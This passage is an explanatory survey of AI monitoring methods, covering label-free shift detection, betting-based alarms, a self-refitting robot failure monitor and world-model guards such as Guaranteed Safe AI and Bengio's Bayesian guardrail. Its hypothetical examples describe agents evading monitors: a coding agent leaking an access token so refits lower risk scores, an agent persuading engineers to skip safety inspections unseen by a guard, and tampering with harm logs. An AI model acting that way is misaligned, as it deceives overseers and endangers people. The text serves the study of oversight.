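Without labeled data, an operator can measure how often two checkers disagree, but not how often both are wrong. If they disagree on 4% of cases, their average error rate is 2% if they share no errors, but 22% if both are wrong on another 20% of cases. Measuring disagreement therefore doesn't reveal shared errors, such as those made by several copies of the same monitor.

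In one of the study's tests, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 gave 50 harmful prompts average scores of 0.81 and 0.78. The disagreement alarm flagged only one prompt. The models agreed because both recognised the danger, but the alarm would also have flagged few prompts if both had missed it.

### Disagreement among variants of one model

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, measure disagreement using variants of a single model. Their method, D3M, trains a model whose last layer can produce many slightly different versions of itself. The operator then takes repeated samples of unlabelled cases from development, counts how often each variant disagrees with the main model, and records the highest disagreement rate in each sample. In use, the operator calculates the highest rate on new cases, and an alarm goes off if it exceeds, for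 example, 90% of the recorded rates.

The method's guarantees apply to an idealised version that can search every rule with a low error rate on the old cases. They also assume that the correct label for a given input stays the same, which would not hold if a new disease changed what a fever meant. If labels do stay the same, any real loss of accuracy makes the checker disagree more with at least one of the low-error rules, because the correct rule is one of them.

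More disagreement, however, doesn't prove that the checker has become less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues state that accuracy must have fallen if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the checker's error rate in development and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any set of inputs has changed. But the inputs on which two rules disagree are themselves a set, so the increase can't exceed κ, and no actual shift can meet the condition. An alarm therefore shows only that equally good rules would now give different verdicts, which makes the checker's accuracy uncertain.

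With enough training data, the idealised method keeps false alarms close to the chosen rate when no good rule disagrees with the checker more than before. If the maximum disagreement among these rules rises, the method will very probably detect the rise given enough new cases. But at any sample size, it can miss a rise in disagreement with one rule if the maximum does not rise. Suppose disagreement with rule A rises from 2% to 10%, while disagreement with rule B falls from 12% to 5%. The maximum falls from 12% to 10%, so the change doesn't trigger an alarm. A more accurate checker makes this less likely, because rules that are at least as good can't differ from it much on the old cases.

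In tests on three datasets with known losses of accuracy, D3M detected 69% to 99% of the shifts when given 50 cases, and 38% to 89% when given ten. Results on heart disease records varied widely from run to run. An older method, Detectron, did better in six of nine comparisons, but it needs the original training data and must fine-tune a model during monitoring.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a model that predicts which hospital patients will die within 14 days. The model, trained on records from before 2018, lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to groups with more and more patients of other ages, its accuracy fell and D3M detected the shift.

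### Betting that something has changed

A threshold based on 50 short streams gives no guarantee about false alarms over months of monitoring. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, control the average time to a false alarm instead. Their program looks at the texts or images received so far and bets on a feature that seems to have become more common. The return on the bet is the feature's value in the next item, minus its average in a calibration set collected before any change:

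r_t = f_t(X_t) − average of f_t over the calibration set

The program then updates its total winnings:

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λr_t)

M starts at zero, λ sets the size of the bet, and the alarm goes off when M reaches 1/α. With λ = 0.5 and a threshold of 1,000, if every return is zero, M grows by one with each item and reaches the threshold at item 1,000. If a change makes every return 0.4, M does so after 29 items.

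The program may switch features at any time, but it must choose before the next item arrives. Its expected return is therefore zero under any strategy as long as nothing has changed. The guarantee that at least 1/α items pass, on average, before a false alarm depends on this.

The guarantee is exact only in the limit of a very large calibration set, although 30 items were enough in the tests. It also requires that the feature's values stay within a fixed range, that the program never uses the calibration set to choose features, and that all items are independent. A coding agent's actions would not be independent, because each depends on what the agent did before.

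In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. A version of the program used a language model to propose features, in the form of questions about each review, and soon found the right one. It detected the change almost as quickly as a monitor that had been given the direction of the change.

Another test used clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, before and after a known update to its model. All the adaptive monitors detected the update sooner than monitors with fixed features. But many of the rheumatologists who used the scribe said its notes had become better organised and contained less unnecessary information, so an operator who took the alarms as a sign of failure would have been wrong.

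The KS test can be faster than betting. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* gave both methods the same 500 reference scores, and the KS test raised an alarm after 27.5 prompts on average, compared with 35.7 for a betting test. That betting test was simpler than Zhou and colleagues' method. It bet only on the classifier's score, whereas the main advantage of their method is that it can learn which signals to monitor.

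### A robot monitor that keeps learning

All these alarms leave the operator to decide what to do next. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a monitor that updates itself after every task. During each attempt, it predicts whether the robot will fail. The robots are controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

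The monitor is a small neural network that reads the robot model's activations. Every layer stays frozen after training except the last, which combines 130 numbers into a risk score. Once an attempt ends, the monitor receives a label, success or failure, and refits the 130 weights to minimise:

error on past attempts + a × (distance from the original weights)²

The second term keeps the weights near their original values while there are few labels. Its influence declines as more labels arrive.

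Jadhav and colleagues first tested the monitor on simulated manipulation tasks in which, without warning, they dimmed the lights, recoloured objects, moved the camera or simulated wear. The refitted monitor was better than the frozen one at ranking failures above successes on four of five test suites, with AUROC gains of 0.021 to 0.050. The fifth showed no clear difference.

They then used 434 recorded runs of four robot models on real arms. Each monitor learned from 15 runs of one task, checked more runs of that task, and was then switched to a different task without warning. Each task had its own fine-tuned version of the robot model, so the model's weights changed along with the task, and the frozen monitor had the same problem as Duan's probes. The table shows AUROC after the switch. The "reset" monitor was told when the task changed and started again with data from the new task.

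| Robot model | Frozen monitor | Reset at the switch | Last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| π₀.₅ | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| π₀ | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| Average | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.656 |

In the first ten runs after a switch, the frozen and refitted monitors both scored 0.53, but in runs 21 to 30 the frozen monitor scored 0.51 and the refitted one scored 0.71. The refitted monitor's average of 0.656 is still modest, and it never ran on a live robot. It used activations reconstructed by replaying the recordings through the robot models.

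They also tested a monitor that retrained on recent attempts whenever a statistical test detected a shift. It ranked failures worse than the frozen monitor on all five simulated test suites and on the suite used for design. On the design suite, the statistical test typically detected a shift 17 attempts late. Retraining automatically after a shift alarm can therefore make a monitor worse if there is too little data.

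People recorded whether each real run succeeded, and these records served as the labels. The method assumes that a correct label follows every attempt, but in practice labels may be late, wrong or missing. An alarm can also affect its own label, as in the sepsis case. If an operator stops a robot because of an alarm, nobody learns whether the attempt would have failed.

### A threshold that moves after successes

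Refitting the weights improves the ranking but doesn't keep false alarms at a chosen rate, so the monitor also adjusts its threshold. It does this only after successful attempts, because an alarm is false only if the attempt succeeds. With a target of 10%, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one success in ten triggers a false alarm.

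After N successes, the overall false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be within 21/N of the target, or about two percentage points after 1,000 successes. The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the monitor catches. It also allows the false-alarm rate to be much higher for a time, and the rate reached 19% to 37% in simulation when light and objects changed together. The rule could not be tested at a 10% target on real runs because only five were available for calibration.

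On one simulated suite, the monitor caught 94% of failures when the researchers adjusted its threshold only after successful attempts. When they adjusted it after every attempt, correct alarms also raised the threshold, and the monitor caught only 29% of failures.

### What partial updating gives up

Refitting can make the monitor worse when nothing has changed. On the first real task, before any switch, the refitted monitor's AUROC averaged 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen one.

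Partial updating also weakens each of the reasons for freezing a checker. This monitor would need retesting after every attempt. Because the other layers are fixed, an update can only recombine the existing features, but that is enough to reverse a verdict. The operator could rerun a fixed set of test cases after each update and reject any update that fails too many.

Verdicts can remain reproducible if the operator saves the 130 weights after every attempt, along with the threshold and any other values that change. The operator could then replay a disputed decision. At eight bytes each, the weights take up about a kilobyte.

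The monitor is harder to protect from the system it oversees, because the outcomes of that system's work now train the monitor. This was a small risk in the robot study, where people judged the results and the robot models were not learning to satisfy the monitor. The risk could be larger with a coding agent. If the agent completes a task but also copies an access token to an outside server, its user may report a success, and the next refit would lower the risk score for similar sessions. The same would happen if the agent's own claims of success served as labels. The labels need to come from a source that the agent can't influence and that checks for harm as well as task completion.

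## Proposals for a bounded AI guard: safety checks that depend on a world model

The robot monitor could learn only from recorded failures. Several researchers have proposed guards for much more capable AI systems. These guards would use a world model, a representation of how actions lead to outcomes, to predict harm before an action runs. They could block a kind of harm that has never happened, provided the world model includes it.

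### What each guard may change

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an AI somewhat more intelligent than people that would protect humanity from dangerous technology for up to 200 years. It would control a huge number of robots and be connected to worldwide surveillance. Its purpose would be to delay the Singularity, the point at which AI far beyond human ability transforms the world, until people know how to make it go well. His 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a guard that would prevent the Singularity forever.

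The Nanny would have preprogrammed goals and strong inhibitions against changing them or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would have to be open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it had misinterpreted its goals, but it would decide for itself whether they were right.

A guard that can't improve quickly would normally fall behind, so Goertzel also wanted the Nanny to stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its goals. This would slow the world down enough for the guard to keep up. When critics asked how the Nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel compared it to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison works only if the Nanny catches every project to build smarter technology early.

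*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against the specification, assuming the world model is right. The verifier's result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

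Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing alone too weak because it assumes that conditions in use will resemble those in the tests. A self-driving car that has completed a million miles safely might no longer be safe if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars. The researchers advise developers to assume that distribution shift will occur, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations.

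*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a guardrail for AI agents that uses a "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. The Scientist AI would evaluate every action an agent proposed, and the guardrail would block or replace any action that exceeded a harm threshold. Anthropic's auto mode also checks actions before they run, but it offers no mathematical bound on harm. The paper leaves open whether the guardrail would be enough against an agent that hides its goals.

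| Proposal | What is fixed | What can change | Who or what changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | Its goals, and a limit on how fast its intelligence grows | Its interpretation of the goals | The Nanny, after hearing people's suggestions |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | The world model and specification behind each guarantee | Both, followed by a new verification | The people who write them, with help from AI tools |
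| Scientist AI guardrail | The harm threshold | How much weight it gives to each explanation of the world | Automatic learning from new observations |

### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics for a guard of this kind. The guard uses many theories, each of which gives a probability for every possible observation and for harm after every action. It starts with a probability for each theory, called the prior. After each observation, it multiplies each theory's probability by the probability that theory had given the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

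Suppose an agent wants to delete a storage volume, and the guard has three theories left.

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of harm if the agent deletes the volume |
|---|---|---|
| The volume holds only old test data | 90% | 0.1% |
| It also holds data that another test needs | 9% | 2% |
| It also holds live customer data | 1% | 40% |

The weighted average is 0.67%, so a guard that used it with a 1% threshold would allow the deletion. The guard in the paper uses the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. With α = 0.05, it keeps the first two theories and estimates the risk at 2%. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three and estimates the risk at 40%, and it blocks the deletion in both cases.

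The result rests on four assumptions. The theories can be numbered one after another, the true theory is among them with a prior above zero, the guard calculates every probability exactly, and harm is an event that either happens or doesn't. The observations need not be independent of one another, and the world may change, as long as the true theory describes how it changes. Then, if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the following holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ:

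true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory the guard has kept

The inequality is obvious whenever the guard has kept the true theory, so the work lies in showing that it probably never drops it. Let W be 1 divided by the true theory's current probability. Suppose the true theory gave the next observation z a probability p*(z), and the weighted average over all the theories was m(z). The update multiplies the true theory's probability by p*(z)/m(z), so:

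new W = W × m(z) / p*(z)

Since z really does occur with probability p*(z), the average of the new W over all possible observations is:

sum of p*(z) × W × m(z) / p*(z) = W × sum of m(z) ≤ W

W therefore never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity with this property has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. So the true theory's probability has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior. If it started at 1%, it has at least a 95% chance of staying above 0.05%, in which case a guard with α below 0.0005 will keep the theory.

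An operator who doesn't know which theory is true usually doesn't know its prior either, so choosing a small enough α involves a guess. The same paper avoided this problem in a simulated game by giving 1,024 theories equal priors. The player had ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. Each action earned a reward, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion, which counted as harm and ended the game.

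A 95% guarantee in this game requires α to be below about 0.00005, and at that level the guard starts by keeping all 1,024 theories. When α was close to zero, the guard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true 50% chance of harm. A guard that used the weighted average, which lacks this guarantee, had no explosions at strict thresholds.

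### When the guard stops updating

The effect of freezing this guard depends on what its operator freezes. If the operator freezes only the probabilities of the guard's theories, the guard still uses new observations to work out what each theory predicts. The bound still holds if the true theory was on the guard's list at the time of the freeze. But the guard can't discard theories that later evidence would have refuted, so it may go on blocking harmless actions.

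If the guard stops taking in observations, the bound applies only to the risk as it looked on the last day of data. Suppose a hosting company keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, and the guard's data end in March. The true theory gives a 5% chance that the company will drop this protection by June, so the guard's estimate allows for that 5%. In June the company drops it and every deletion becomes permanent, but the frozen guard still assigns this a 5% probability.

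Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations from an unchanging source. It needs no α, but it holds only after some unspecified number of observations, so an operator who freezes the guard can't tell whether it has reached that number.

### When no theory is true

If the true theory isn't on the list, its prior is zero. Then no positive α is small enough, so the theorem gives no guarantee, however long the guard keeps learning.

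Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and a guard that considers only two biased ones. Suppose the guard's theories are that heads comes up 70% of the time or 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. Ten more heads than tails would make the odds about 4,800 to 1. More than a third of the time, 100 tosses of a fair coin produce a gap at least that large in one direction or the other. The guard would therefore often be almost certain of a false theory, and with further tosses it would eventually become almost certain of the other one, switching back and forth forever.

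When observations are independent, the probability at least concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, as measured by how well they predict what the guard observes. But two theories can predict those observations equally well and disagree completely about harm that nobody observes.

### Harm by persuasion

Consider a guard that models files and network traffic but not persuasion. It oversees a coding agent at a factory where engineers inspect the machines by hand before installing new control software. To finish sooner, the agent sends the engineers false but convincing reasons to skip the inspection. Suppose 5% of these messages lead someone to miss a dangerous fault.

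The guard checks a short text being sent to an approved address. It starts with two equally probable theories, one putting the chance of harm from such a message at 0.1% and the other at 1%. Both estimates are below its 2% threshold, so it allows the message.

As the guard predicted, the message arrives, no file disappears and no secret leaves the network. The data don't show the skipped inspection, and if someone is injured months later, nobody connects the injury with the message. After 200 messages there have been about ten missed faults, but the guard has recorded all 200 messages as harmless. Updating on that record lowers the probability it gives the more cautious theory from 50% to about 14%, even though that theory is more accurate. A shift alarm on the same data wouldn't go off either.

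The guard needs a theory in which messages can change what people do, and a way to find out when they have. Neither faster checking nor retraining on more of the same records would help here.

A designer could add a theory in which messages cause harm that nobody records. It predicts the same observations as the other theories would if no harm occurred, so clean records can't refute it. With a small enough α, the guard would keep this theory and block the messages, but it might then block every message permanently, including useful ones. Bengio and colleagues list such excessive caution as an open problem. One remedy they suggest is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour for the agent.

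They also analyse an agent that tampers with the record of harm. One theory defines harm by what really happens, and another by what the log shows. The two make identical predictions until the log first fails, so a sufficiently cautious guard will keep both until then. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guard can try to prevent the first attempt. But after a successful attempt, the evidence favours the theory based on the log. In the factory there is no first failure to prevent, because the log never included harm by persuasion.

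### The time for a verdict and the risk over many actions

All three proposals would need to judge actions quickly. Bengio and colleagues list the amount of computation the Bayesian guard needs as an unsolved problem. Estimating the theories' probabilities is difficult, and the guard has to search for the most cautious plausible theory at run time. They suggest training a neural network in advance to approximate these calculations. This would make each judgment faster, but the proof doesn't cover the network's errors, and an agent might learn to exploit them.

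A blocking guard that is slow to reach a verdict delays the agents' work but doesn't make it less safe. The 300 coding agents from the trading example take 12,000 actions an hour in total. If each verdict takes 30 seconds, checking those actions requires 100 copies of the guard, and each agent still waits 20 minutes for every 40 actions.

Guaranteed Safe AI can move much of this work to the system under review. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the position paper, describes a gatekeeper that accepts an action only if the AI supplies a proof that the action meets the specification. The gatekeeper only has to check the proof, which he says is simple and takes little computation. Finding a proof may take the AI much longer, and for many actions no proof may exist.

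Goertzel criticised government regulators for being too slow, but did not estimate how many events the Nanny would have to judge or how long each judgement would take. The Nanny would have worldwide surveillance, so its coverage could be high. It could also reduce the number of events it had to judge by restricting new technology.

Small risks add up even if every verdict is immediate and correct. If each permitted action has an independent chance p of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action among n is:

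1 − (1 − p)^n

In the simulated game, a guard that used the true theory still allowed frequent explosions at a threshold of 10%. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions, each with a 10% risk, have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. The coding agents would need a far stricter threshold. If each action had a 0.01% risk, 12,000 actions in an hour would have about a 70% chance of causing harm. To keep the chance of harm below 1% an hour, the average risk per action would have to be less than one in a million.

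An operator could set a limit on the agent's total risk, much like the limit on total positions that could have stopped Knight Capital. The guard would add up its risk estimates for the actions it permitted and stop the agent when the total reached the limit. The harm bound suits this approach because it holds for all steps at once with probability 1 − δ, so the chance of harm is at most δ plus the limit. With cautious estimates, though, the total could reach the limit long before the agent had done anything dangerous.

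Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could limit how often harm of a given size may occur per year. An annual limit would already account for the risk that accumulates during the year, but a guarantee for a shorter period has to be correspondingly stricter. If it allows a 0.01% chance of a violation each hour, the chance of at least one violation over a year of continuous operation can reach 58%. The Nanny would have to meet an even stricter standard, since a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per year adds up to about 18% over 200 years.

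### Can a guarantee about a model protect the world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, where the harm happens. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 had no bugs that would make it fail. The proof did not cover a short circuit or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

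Dickson also doubts that anyone could model the most serious threats. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single minimal cell's life, whereas predicting the effects of a new virus would mean simulating an entire human body for years. To predict whether a chatbot's answer might spread misinformation, the designers wouldn't even know whose minds to model.

Part of this objection is aimed at a stronger claim than the position paper makes. Dickson says that advocates mostly hope to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the safety specification can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. But guaranteeing a limit of 0.1% depends on the world model as much as guaranteeing a limit of zero does.

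Nora Ammann, another co-author of the position paper, answers the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One of her main replies is that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, it may not predict a machine's exact temperature but can still correctly predict that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. She also proposes checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating the body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

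A cautious range covers uncertainty in a quantity the designers know about, such as temperature, but it doesn't help with an effect that the model leaves out. Biology may contain many such effects. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that about 40% of RNA is "just unknown" and that models of this kind are far beyond current science.

Omohundro's version requires less knowledge of biology. The gatekeeper would check each request against a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board, and the DNA synthesis machine would make only those sequences. Matching requests to a list is one of the few tasks with an exactly correct verifier, although the board could still approve a harmful sequence by mistake.

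Ammann also recommends a fallback for when the model is wrong. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and if the two diverge, the system switches to a simpler, more conservative controller. In one such design, the verifier looks at least two steps ahead and checks that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety. If it couldn't, the simple controller takes over at the next step. This means the verifier doesn't have to prove that the advanced AI is safe indefinitely.

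A commenter who had attended the workshop where the position paper was drafted called this monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The monitoring makes sense if the guarantee is conditional on the model, because it tests whether the model is accurate. However, it can check the model's predictions only about things it measures. In the factory example, the files and traffic would match the predictions, so the fallback would never start.

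Ammann would mostly address persuasion by restricting what the AI does. She thinks Guaranteed Safe AI suits electrical grids and supply chains, but that specifying safety for a chatbot seems intractable because natural language is too open-ended. When a powerful AI solves a well-defined problem, the verifier could require proof that its answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, a choice that conveys at most one bit of information and leaves almost no room to hide a message or choose persuasive words.

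Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work could meet that condition. The condition excludes most writing, advice and ordinary programming, where many answers are acceptable. Ammann suggests that designers could instead limit the AI's freedom to choose among those answers, though this would be less rigorous. The workshop participant objected that advocates of these methods use closed, well-understood domains to show that guarantees are feasible, but use the dangers of general AI to show that they are necessary. Ammann responds that Guaranteed Safe AI need not solve every problem, and that secure critical infrastructure would already reduce the damage a rogue AI or person could do.

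People would also revise the models. Ammann argues that an explicit world model and specification let outsiders look for errors, which is hard to do with rules a neural network has learned. Narrow AI tools could search for gaps by generating surprising consequences of the current specification. Each revision requires a new verification, so the time between updates matters for these guards too, and it could be especially important for the Scientist AI. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. The Scientist AI's developers would therefore have to improve it whenever the agents improved.

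The Nanny would be the hardest of these guards to revise. According to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making one safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a "Friendly" superintelligence. Goertzel considered the Nanny much easier to build because it would not have to preserve its goals while making itself vastly more intelligent. He conceded, though, that it might misinterpret the instruction to stay open to correction, in which case people could point out the mistake but not fix it.

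### What existed by late 2026

The Nanny remained a proposal, but some tools for Guaranteed Safe AI already existed, mainly in software, where the world model can be close to complete. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel, and AI models trained to write proofs. The success rate of these models on one benchmark rose from 26% to 63% in a year.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme called Safeguarded AI, first led by Dalrymple and now by Ammann. The programme originally planned to build tools for modelling and verification, along with specialised AI systems to use them. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), it dropped its investment in the specialised systems because general AI models were improving so quickly, and focused on the tools instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the work on a general-purpose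 workflow as cancelled. ARIA expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, which fits Ammann's advice to start with well-understood domains.

Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI. In July 2026 his team published a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training such a system is very unlikely to produce a dangerous one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the training never rewards the system for the real-world consequences of its answers, so it has no incentive to manipulate people. This addresses whether the guard would be honest, but an honest guard can still give a low estimate for a harm that its theories leave out.

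LawZero has also secured 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany for researchers and computing, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. On 10 November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the guardrail as still under construction. The 2024 paper tested the harm bound only in the ten-action game, where the true theory was always on the guard's list.
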